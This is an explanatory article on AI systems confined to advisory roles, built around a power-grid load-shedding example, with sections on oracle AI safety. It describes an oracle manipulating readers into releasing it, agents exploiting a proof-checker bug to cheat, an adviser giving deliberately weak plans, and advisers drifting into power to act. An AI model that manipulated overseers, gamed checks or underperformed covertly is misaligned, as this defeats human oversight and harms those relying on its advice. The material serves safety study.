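# Advisory-only roles for AI: advice on the record, with no power to act

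## What an advisory-only role is

An advisory-only role is a position whose holder has a duty to give advice but no power to act on it. Someone else makes the decision and answers for it. Staff officers have long advised commanders this way, and civil servants have long advised ministers. Engineers and AI researchers have now adopted the same arrangement where a wrong action by an AI system could do serious harm. The system studies the situation and recommends what to do, and a person makes the decision and carries it out.

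AI researchers call the system at the centre of such an arrangement an oracle. LessWrong, an online forum on AI and rationality, defines an oracle in *Oracle AI* as a very intelligent system that only answers questions and has no ability to act in the world. People have long disputed whether this restriction makes the system safe, since its answers still affect the world through its readers. The advisory-only role also covers those readers, how the advice reaches them, and the record they keep of it.

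### A district and an overloaded line

Suppose an AI system in a control room monitors a region's high-voltage grid. It uses live measurements to work out what would happen if another line failed. On a hot afternoon, with air conditioners running and one large line already out for repairs, it finds that losing one particular line would overload a neighbouring line. The overloaded line would then shut off automatically, its load would shift to other lines, and the failures could spread across the region. The system recommends immediately cutting supply to one district of 40,000 households, and the operator on shift decides whether to do it.

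Grid engineers call such a cut load shedding, and a real control room ordered one on 25 May 2025. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, described the event to Louisiana's utility regulator in *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). At 4:00 pm a study showed that losing one 500-kilovolt line could set off uncontrolled, cascading blackouts. Reliability rules allow 30 minutes to correct such a condition. At 4:21 MISO ordered Entergy, which serves New Orleans, to shed 500 megawatts, and at 4:30 it ordered a second utility, Cleco, to shed 100 more. The Louisiana House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 257* (Bayham, 2025) gives Entergy's count of the customers affected as about 52,000 in Orleans Parish, 36,000 in Jefferson Parish and 12,500 in two smaller parishes. MISO's account shows the scale of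 the decision and the time available for it, though it mentions no AI adviser.

The opposite error can do far more harm. On 14 August 2003, three large power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and failed within 37 minutes, leading to a blackout across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), by about 15:46 only dropping at least 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented it. Nobody tried, and by then it may already have been too late. An operator who receives the AI system's recommendation could therefore make a serious mistake either by dropping load or by waiting.

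### The four parts

The AI system in the example is the *adviser*, the person or system that gives a recommendation but is not permitted to carry it out. In a well-built arrangement, it is also unable to do so. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners, favours designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system and give it no standing access back in, so that the adviser gets the measurements it needs but cannot reach the switches.

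An *advisory-only role* is a role with a duty to advise and no *discretionary authority*, which is the power to choose between courses of action and have the choice carried out, by oneself or by someone else. MISO, a coordinator, had this authority when it told the utilities to shed load and they did so. An AI system would have the same authority if staff had to carry out its recommendations, even if it had no connection to the equipment.

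Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, describes what the duty in that definition could involve. It contains draft instructions for an AI that is "not a decision-maker". Under the draft, the AI should make a recommendation when it knows enough, disagree openly and give its reasons, and be open about why it raises further considerations. If the person still chooses otherwise, the AI should help as far as its rules against causing harm allow. In the control room, such an adviser would argue for cutting off the district and, if the operator refused, help with what the operator chose to try instead.

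The operator is the *decider*: the named person who may accept or reject the advice and who answers for the result. The freedom to reject is easy to lose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a mode called "AI-assisted full human control", in which the human operator carries out every action but the AI may also take over "decision selection". If it does, the operator only carries out the AI's choice, and the arrangement is advisory in name only. A decider must also be free to accept the advice, and an operator who expects to lose the job for blacking out a district is hardly free to do so. After the 2003 blackout, the task force recommended shielding operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability or retaliation, and the U.S. Department of Energy took up that recommendation in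 its final implementation report.

The way advice is presented affects how much the human decides. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room, gives operators several plans for relieving congested lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues prefer this to a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject, because it draws on the operator's expertise and guards against both too much reliance and too little. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead, so operators have time to compare the plans. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a more limited form of advice for the same kind of work. The dispatcher monitors the network at five-minute resolution and receives one recommended action, with its predicted effect and the system's confidence in it. The dispatcher can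 accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for a different action, running a simulation by hand if necessary.

In practice, people who decide on an AI's advice do more than accept or reject it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several options for air traffic controllers: accepting the AI's recommendation, overriding it, modifying it, checking it with pilots or supervisors, switching off the AI function for a time, and escalating to technical support. The grid operator could likewise cut off half the district, or call a neighbouring control room to ask what its instruments show. Every option on the list except accepting and overriding takes time, and the operator in the example has little of it.

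The last part is the *attribution log*, a record of who or what gave each piece of advice and why, who received it and what that person decided. CISA and ASD's ACSC want utilities and factories to log an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from that of any human user or ordinary machine. Air traffic control systems log every action a controller takes, including voice traffic. An attribution log has to join these two kinds of record, which existing practice keeps separately, so that an investigator can compare the advice given at 4:00 pm with the decision made at 4:21 and see what the operator knew. Many companies do not yet have such a log. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), a report for the trade journal Utility Dive, quotes an expert who thinks few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used,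 what actions it had taken and why.

### What is not advice

A veto is one of several arrangements that resemble advice but give the AI system more power than it first seems. Suppose the grid will collapse unless someone acts within half an hour, and the operator cannot cut off the district until the AI system agrees. The system cannot start anything, but it can choose a blackout by refusing to let the operator shed load. An adviser may object, and the objection should be logged, but the operator can go ahead regardless.

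A binding advisory is a recommendation that the recipient must follow unless doing so is unsafe. The operator still operates the switch, but may judge only whether cutting off the district would be dangerous, not whether it is wise or whether cutting off a smaller district would be enough.

With delegated action, the utility authorises the AI system in advance to cut off the district by itself whenever the flow on a line passes a set limit. People have still made a decision, but in general terms and perhaps months earlier, and nobody reviews the conditions on the particular afternoon. Grids already contain simple devices of this kind, which drop load automatically when the frequency of the current falls too far. AI research now covers both advisory and delegated systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) contrasts two systems for power grids, GAIA and Grid-Agent.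 GAIA leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. Grid-Agent tries out remedial actions in an isolated environment, checks them with a second AI component and can reverse them before it accepts them. These precautions are sensible, but they are software checks on software and don't give a person the decision.

An AI agent that acts once a person clicks "approve" is the closest thing to an advisory-only system. The two may look identical to the operator, since both can show a proposed cut, a reason and a button on the screen. But the agent already has the credentials to open the circuit breakers, so a software fault, a stolen account or a changed setting could let it act without approval. An advisory-only system has no such credentials, so if the operator walks out, no cut happens. Carrying out the cut in person also makes the operator look at which breakers serve the district, and perhaps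 notice that one of the circuits supplies a hospital. Clicking "approve" doesn't require that check, however carefully the operator reads the proposal.

Switching by hand takes minutes and mistakes are easy to make, so approving a clear summary with a click might serve the 40,000 households better than a hurried sequence of manual steps. An advisory-only design accepts the delay and the risk of mistakes so that the AI system has no means of acting.

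### Why anyone wants it, and the price

The main advantage of an advisory-only role is that someone can catch an error in the advice before it causes an outage. When AI systems control equipment directly, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The other advantage is that a person who can be held accountable makes the decision. Bayham's resolution urged a committee of the Louisiana House to investigate the outage of May 2025, and a committee can question the people who gave the order and hold their employer to account, which it cannot usefully do with a model. The drawbacks are slower decisions and more labour. MISO's first order came 21 minutes into a 30-minute allowance, and any time an operator spends checking an AI system's advice comes out of the same allowance. A utility must also pay skilled people to work every shift and stay in practice,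 even if the AI system's advice is right nearly every time.

### Five ways it can fail

The advice may be bad or manipulative. For much of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, MISO's analysis software could not produce a usable assessment of the grid, partly because its model still treated a failed line as live. A language model given the same faulty data might instead return a fluent, confident answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial plant. Manipulation is harder to spot. An adviser could accurately report the danger of collapse but leave out that a nearby power station could raise its output within ten minutes. The operator would then cut off the district unnecessarily, even though everything the adviser said was true.

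Even when the advice is good, the person deciding may follow it without judging it. Psychologists call relying too heavily on a machine's suggestions automation bias. After a summer of sound recommendations, the operator may cut off the district within seconds of the alert. The log will then show a named person, a time and a decision, even though the operator exercised no judgement. The habit also becomes harder to break, because operators who rarely work out a remedy themselves get worse at noticing when the machine's remedy is wrong.

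The decider might also ignore the advice. In 2003 the alarm system at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of that year's blackout, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room noticed. When the neighbouring utility AEP reported that a line between the two companies had tripped and come back at 14:27, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A decider is entitled to reject advice, and the operator's own screens showed nothing wrong. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force faulted the operator for never following up the discrepancy between AEP's report and those screens.

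Sometimes a decision comes too late even though everyone does the job properly. At about 15:35 the same afternoon, AEP saw that an overload was threatening on that line and asked PJM, the coordinator for its part of the grid, to work out 350 megawatts of relief. The line failed for good six minutes later, while the two were still discussing the options. Delay is hard to fix because the obvious remedies for blind obedience make it worse. Forethought's draft has the adviser ask, when the stakes are unusually high, whether the person ought to be deciding quickly or alone. That is good advice for a chief executive with a month to think, but it uses up time that a grid operator at ten past four may not have.

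Finally, the adviser may gradually acquire the power to act, even if no one intends it. The utility gives the AI system control of a few small circuits at night, when staff are scarce, then of larger ones, then adds an approve button for the daytime shift because switching by hand is slow. Each step follows a good record. Some of these changes are open policy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues treat full human control as the starting point for *GridOptions* and expect to explore more advanced modes once the tool has proved reliable and explainable. A utility that takes such a step openly can debate it and reverse it. This is harder when the manual still describes the system as advisory but the operators no longer remember how to shed the load themselves.

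## Whether an AI that only answers questions is safe

According to LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI" for a machine that only answers questions. The idea appealed to researchers who saw no reason why machines should stop at human intelligence and did not know how to give a more intelligent machine good goals. An oracle might still be very useful. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box*, from the machine's physical security to the questions people could safely ask it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

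The case for oracles depends on three premises: an oracle has no means of acting on the world, it has no aim beyond answering, and people can judge its answers before acting on them. If all three were true, the worst the AI system in the grid control room could do is make an honest mistake, which the operator would have a chance to catch.

### Answers as actions

If the AI system in the control room recommends cutting off the district and the operator agrees, 40,000 households lose power because of what appeared on a screen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, argues that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are pieces of text. It differs from other agents only in degree, having less control over events and a narrower channel for influencing them.

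In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst case, because a design that is safe against an unlimited intelligence should also be safe against a weaker one. They imagined a perfectly sealed machine of unlimited intelligence, trained to maximise a score called its reward. They supposed that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, whether through a trick, a bribe, a threat or innocent-looking advice with delayed effects, and that release would bring it more reward than any honest answer. Such a machine would always give an answer that leads to its release. They admitted that nobody knew how easy it would be to manipulate people this way.

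One of their two remedies is to limit the oracle to a few possible answers. A "low-bandwidth" oracle picks from a list that people have checked beforehand, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no. In the control room, the AI system could choose among a dozen plans for shedding load that engineers had written in advance, but could add nothing of its own.

Even a short list needs precautions. The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because otherwise a series of answers, each harmless alone, could add up to a harmful message. Answers from two oracles could also combine this way. Suppose engineers trust any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, but the two halves together might form a message that nobody has checked.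 Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

The more serious drawback of restricting an oracle to short answers is that it can't explain them. An operator who sees only "plan 7" isn't exposed to a manipulative argument, but also doesn't see the reasons that would show whether the plan is any good. Tightening the restriction therefore strengthens the premise that the oracle won't manipulate people, but weakens the premise that people can judge its answers.

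### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle that aims only to be accurate and doesn't try to escape can still do damage, because publishing a forecast sometimes changes the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail this month, and the bank's depositors read the forecast. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm, and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 95%. The oracle's owners score it by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, a common measure of accuracy, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the forecast is q and the true probability of failure is p, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

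| Published forecast | Probability of failure that follows | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Once published, a forecast that the bank has a 5% chance of failing is correct, and so is a forecast of 95%. The two tie for the lowest penalty, even though the bank fails 1 time in 20 after the first and 19 times in 20 after the second.

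If the bank had a 10% chance of failing even with calm depositors, the best reassuring forecast would carry a penalty of 0.09, while the alarming one would still carry 0.0475. Scoring for accuracy would then favour the bank run, because a bank in collapse is easier to predict than one that is probably sound. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that an oracle that aims only to minimise its future prediction errors gains by making the world more predictable and by steering its users towards questions with predictable answers.

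Warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a forecast that prevents itself from coming true. Suppose regulators rescue the bank whenever its forecast chance of failure reaches 50%, and that the bank's actual chance of failure is 5% with a rescue and 95% without one. Then no forecast can be accurate. A warning of 95% triggers the rescue and gets a penalty of about 0.86. A forecast of exactly 50% scores best, and it happens to trigger the rescue, but it doesn't tell the regulators how serious the danger was. Likewise, if the AI system warns of an overload on the grid and the operator sheds load in time, the overload never happens, and a crude accuracy score counts the warning as a false alarm.

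### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing events. Each time the oracle answers, a random device determines whether to hide the answer. Usually people get to read it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

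In symbols, the reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it was asked about, S is the accuracy score, and I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, and a hidden answer cannot affect F, so the oracle does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a causal diagram. The actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by changing that state. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the world model that the AI uses for planning.

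This solves the regulators' problem. Without a forecast they would do nothing and the bank would probably fail, so the oracle answers 95%, the regulators read it, and they step in. It helps less with the nervous depositors. If the bank would have a 5% chance of failing without a forecast, the oracle answers 5% and everyone stays calm. But if rumours have already raised that chance to 60%, the oracle answers 60%, and publishing the figure sets off a run. The oracle had no incentive to cause the run, but that doesn't make the bank any less likely to fail.

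Armstrong and O'Rourke showed a related limit in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers reacted to published forecasts. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.

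The design also restricts the questions people can ask, since an automatic system must be able to grade every hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tries the treatment and reports the result even when the answer stays hidden. This is a serious obstacle for the grid operator, because training an oracle on whether cutting off the district would prevent a collapse means someone would sometimes have to cut it off without having seen the advice.

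Hiding answers is also dangerous during an emergency. Hiding one answer in a hundred means deliberately leaving the control room's operator without advice in one emergency out of a hundred. The operator would naturally ask again, which breaks the design. If the oracle can predict a second request after a hidden answer, its first forecast describes a world in which people read the second forecast, and this brings back the influence that the design was supposed to remove. The counterfactual oracle suits slow, measurable questions, such as next quarter's demand for electricity, much better than urgent decisions like the one at ten past four.

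### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to build a system with no aim beyond answering questions. It combines a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with a predictor, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites Scientist AI as a prominent example of an oracle. In June 2026, Scientist AI's designers gave a formal argument that the predictor is safe.

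The predictor outputs probabilities. Training pushes these towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have given a fixed set of data and a broad initial range of theories about how the world works. Several design features are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring other aims.

An ordinary language model learns by imitating human text, including text in which people lie, plead and scheme. For Scientist AI, engineers label each record in the data as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proved theorem, or a statement that someone made. A Flat Earth Society page that describes the Earth as accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why someone made it. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, such a system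 would have treated AEP's phone call about the tripped line as evidence to explain, alongside the readings on FirstEnergy's screens.

During training, engineers also must not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happened after people read its forecasts. A version that made its forecasts come true by frightening depositors would therefore not be rewarded or chosen for doing so. Engineers can add those later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

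The predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers. Someone can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 5%, then ask again for 95%. Software around the predictor, which the designers call a scaffold, then looks for a figure that remains correct after publication. In the example with nervous depositors, both 5% and 95% pass this test. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as a preference for the less harmful outcome. This improves on an accuracy score that treats the two as equal. But whoever writes the rule is deciding whether a bank survives, and in an advisory-only arrangement that decision belongs to a named person.

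Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses a predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large.

#### Why deception would be costly

Training might still accidentally produce a predictor that deceives people. The designers argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require a long series of deceptive answers. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm a hundred healthy users, the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger of perhaps a hundred critical messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given such error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

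The designers offer that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. They also argue that a deceptive predictor must keep its false answers consistent when people rephrase a question, translate it, ask about its implications or compare the answer with measurements. Because training penalises inconsistencies, the same process that makes the predictor accurate also makes a coordinated lie hard to sustain.

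According to the theorem, the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. If predictors are grouped before training by how far they are from the ideal answers, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. The proof is short, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Experiments could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but a failed search would not prove that R is small.

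The argument also assumes that the training data reveal enough about the world, that the theories the predictor considers include a correct one, and that the predictor interprets statements in factual form as people do. Even a perfectly honest predictor must be safe over its whole series of answers, since tiny risks from many answers could add up to a large one. The designers specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so the argument does not cover today's chatbots.

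For a grid operator, the most important limit of the argument about coordination is that it applies only to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. One wrong recommendation at ten past four could black out a region. Errors can also be coordinated without deception, because one false input, like the one that misled MISO's software in 2003, can distort every answer that depends on it. The guardrail also has a gap, because it treats giving no answer as the safe choice. Its designers acknowledge that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis, and an overloaded line with a 30-minute limit is one of them.

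#### Tools, agents and two objections

An adviser often needs to look things up or run a simulation. Scientist AI's designers allow this if the tool serves only to make the current answer more accurate, its results enter the predictor only as information, and training does not teach the predictor to influence the world through its requests. New documents must be labelled in the same way as the original data. If a separate component learns which tools to use, it must be rewarded only for improving predictions, regardless of what other effects its requests have. Under these rules, the grid AI could simulate a line failure, but engineers could not reward it because its requests led operators to shed less load.

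A larger limitation, which the designers acknowledge, is that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. Software could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and repeat. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the predictor had no goals of its own. The designers suggest using the predictor as a guardrail for agents that people do not trust. This is a reasonable use, but it means that a safe predictor can still be part of an unsafe system.

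Genewein and colleagues are not persuaded that oracles avoid the problems of agents. They object that an oracle minimising its future errors has reason to control events and manipulate users. This is a strong objection to a system that learns from the results of its own answers. Scientist AI's training rules target this incentive, but it is still unclear whether a real training process can follow them. Chatbots mostly are not trained under such rules. Mattsson and colleagues note that the usual training methods reward answers that people or other AI systems approve of, and so favour responses that satisfy the user. A system trained this way has learned to please its readers, which is an aim beyond answering their questions.

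Mattsson and colleagues raise different doubts. If one developer can build a highly capable oracle, others can too, so nobody should assume there will be only one. They also ask why such a system would not act directly or try to change its confinement. This is less of a concern for Scientist AI, whose design is meant to leave the predictor with nothing to gain from acting. It is harder to answer their point that an oracle must already be able to tell good uses from bad if it is to help well-meaning people more than malicious ones. Making that distinction is part of the alignment problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. Scientist AI's designers leave it to people, who must specify the harm that the guardrail looks for, a task the designers describe as very difficult.

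### Whether people can judge the answers

The danger of a manipulative oracle depends on whether its readers can reliably see through it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a supervisor into releasing it. The AI player succeeded surprisingly often, though games among volunteers are weak evidence. They also describe news programs that pick stories to reinforce what their users already think as a feeble kind of manipulative oracle that already exists. These programs don't need clever arguments because they control what their users see.

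An expert is better able to check a technical claim than a reader is to check the news. A grid operator can compare the AI system's account with the flow on each line and rerun the study of what would happen if a line failed. These checks work best for statements about the present state of the grid. They work less well for forecasts, and least well for what the adviser has left out, such as a nearby power station that could have raised its output. Operators may also rely on the machine instead of using their own judgement.

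Checking also gets harder as the adviser becomes more capable. Genewein and colleagues warn that once a system is better than any person at a task, people can no longer compare its work with human solutions or review it fast enough themselves. Automatic checks can also fail. In a case study they describe, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. A control room that accepted every plan its simulation software approved would be relying on that software having no such bug.

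Weak advice is particularly hard to notice. Mattsson and colleagues consider having an oracle give deliberately imperfect advice so that a malicious reader gains less from it. They caution that this could amount to manipulating honest users, who would get worse advice than the system could give.

An oracle might also give poor advice without being asked to. Suppose the grid AI had an aversion to cutting off homes and prepared those plans carelessly. The operator would see a poor plan for cutting off the district and a better one for waiting, and with no other answer to check against, would have no reason to suspect the comparison. An adviser that objected openly would at least give the operator an argument to weigh. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss the same problem with an oracle asked which research project is most likely to succeed, and they suggest funding its choice alongside another picked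 at random. A utility cannot cut off districts at random for comparison, so it would have to test its adviser regularly on cases where engineers already knew what a good plan looked like.

### When honest advice does harm

An oracle's advice could leave even careful readers worse off, even if the oracle were honest and had no hidden aims. Mattsson and colleagues give an everyday example. When they asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it declined. When they wrote that a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy and asked what to watch for, it listed the tactics. The list helps a victim, but anyone planning the same behaviour can use it too.

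They prove a general version of this for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A defender and an attacker can each do only limited calculations, and an AI with no such limits gives advice that both can read. If the advice always lets the defender find the best defence, an attacker who can calculate at least as well as the defender can always find the best attack. This is because working out either side's best strategy from scratch is hard, but anyone who knows the best defence can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be much easier. A published list of the lines a utility should protect first would help a saboteur in this way.

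Sometimes public advice helps nobody. In one game from Mattsson and colleagues, two players each choose one of two places to search for treasure. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets a half. Without advice, both average a half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average rises to three quarters, but if it tells both players, the average returns to a half. In another of their games, the AI can help the defender more by withholding some information than by disclosing everything. Revealing the situation only when the information favours the defender raises the defender's average from a half to three quarters, while revealing it every time does not raise it.

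Outside zero-sum games, an honest adviser can seriously harm its own side. In another example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which makes only a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. The defender then gets an AI that knows the truth, can prove it publicly and always acts in the defender's interest. When the defender is strong, the AI announces this, the attacker stays away, and the defender's payoff is 3. When the defender is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker infers the weakness from the silence and launches a major attack, and the payoff is −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Similarly, if a utility's AI system publicly certified the grid as secure on the days when it was, an attacker could tell when it was vulnerable.

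In these examples the attacker benefits from hearing the advice, or from noticing its absence, so one remedy is to control who receives it. Mattsson and colleagues suggest screening users and encrypting the advice so that only the intended recipient can read it. They warn that an attacker may imitate a legitimate user, perhaps behaving well for a long time to obtain valuable advice later. Controlling access is easier in a control room than with a public chatbot, because the staff on shift are already known.

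Private advice is not always enough either. In another game, the defender can guess which of two situations holds or decline to guess, and a wrong guess greatly reduces the defender's payoff. Without an adviser, the defender declines, the attacker responds with a fairly mild move, and the defender's payoff is 3. With an AI that privately reveals the situation, the defender guesses correctly every time. The attacker never hears the advice but knows the defender is getting it, and so switches to a harsher move that reduces the defender's payoff to 2.

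## Whether the person advised really decides

Unlike the players in those games, real people don't make perfect use of the advice they receive, so an advisory-only role also depends on the decider's *independent judgement*. A decider who has it weighs the advice against other evidence, and would decide differently if that evidence pointed the other way. Suppose two grid operators both cut off the district at 4:10 pm. One has only read the AI system's recommendation. The other has also compared the system's warning with the flow on each line, and would have caught a mistake that the first would have missed.

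One way judgement can fail is automation bias, which means relying too much on the machine. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. FirstEnergy's operators made something like an error of omission in 2003, after their alarms stopped working.

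The other failure is ignoring sound advice, as when FirstEnergy's operator dismissed AEP's report of a tripped line. Correcting one failure can easily worsen the other. If a utility warns its operators not to trust the AI system, they will reject more of its bad recommendations, but probably more of its good ones too.

### How much a person can add

Suppose the AI system in the control room gives sound recommendations 90% of the time, or 900 times out of 1,000. Suppose also that when the operator rejects a recommendation and chooses something else, that choice is right half the time, whether or not the recommendation was sound. An operator can reject sound advice and still be right because an overloaded line may have more than one good remedy.

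| What the operator does | Sound advice rejected | Unsound advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Follows 80%, chosen at random | 180 | 20 | 820 (82%) |
| Follows 95% of sound and 40% of unsound advice | 45 | 60 | about 908 (91%) |

The second operator looks more independent than the first but does much worse. Rejecting 180 sound recommendations turns 90 right decisions into wrong ones, while rejecting 20 unsound recommendations corrects only 10 wrong ones. The third operator rejects about half as many recommendations as the second, but most of those are unsound, so the operator loses about 22 right decisions and gains 30.

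A person therefore adds accuracy only by telling good advice from bad. If the AI system is right with probability a, and the operator rejects a share x of its good advice and a share y of its bad advice, the operator improves on the system only when (1 − a)y is greater than ax. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. The third operator meets this condition, rejecting 60% of bad recommendations and 5% of good ones.

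The standard for the operator rises steeply as the adviser improves. If the system is right 99% of the time, the operator has to reject bad recommendations at more than 99 times the rate of good ones to do more good than harm. An operator who caught 60% of the bad recommendations could therefore reject only about 0.6% of the good ones.

The result also depends on how well the operator copes without the advice. If the third operator's own choices were right 80% of the time instead of half, they would make the right decision about 94% of the time. If rejecting sound advice always led to a wrong decision, they would be right only 88.5% of the time, which is worse than following all the advice. Utilities therefore have a reason to keep operators in practice at solving problems themselves, even when the AI system is usually better at it.

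Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally serious, which is unrealistic. If one of the 60 bad recommendations that the third operator catches would have blacked out a region, catching it matters far more than the 22 or so decisions lost. A utility could reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy for protection against the worst errors, if its operators really do catch them.

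### An American legal test for advice

American law has had to decide when medical software merely advises. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets this exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind anyone legally. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

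1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

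The first two criteria concern the software's input data. Under the FDA's guidance, one blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. An AI system that reads live measurements from a power grid would fail an equivalent test, however it worded its advice. The third criterion excludes software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement. It also excludes advice to patients, who usually cannot check it as a doctor could.

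The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of independent judgement. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it, and for which patients
- what data it needs, how to obtain them, and how good they must be
- how the developers built and tested the underlying method, on what data, and with what results in clinical studies
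- for each patient, the facts behind the recommendation and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

The last item would have been useful in control rooms in 2003, when MISO's software still treated a failed line as live. The FDA also wants developers to put the most important information first, because a doctor cannot review forty pages of documentation in five minutes.

One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding the criterion is. A tool reads a patient's latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. It fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the doctor has plenty of time and the right training. The doctor cannot see which information it used from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which factors most influenced the list. But a tool for kidney failure passes if it names the guidelines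 it applies, shows how the patient matches them, and flags missing data.

The criteria concern what developers intend the software to do, not what doctors do with it. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. But a tool could meet every criterion and still be used in a clinic where tired doctors accept whatever it recommends.

#### Too little time to check

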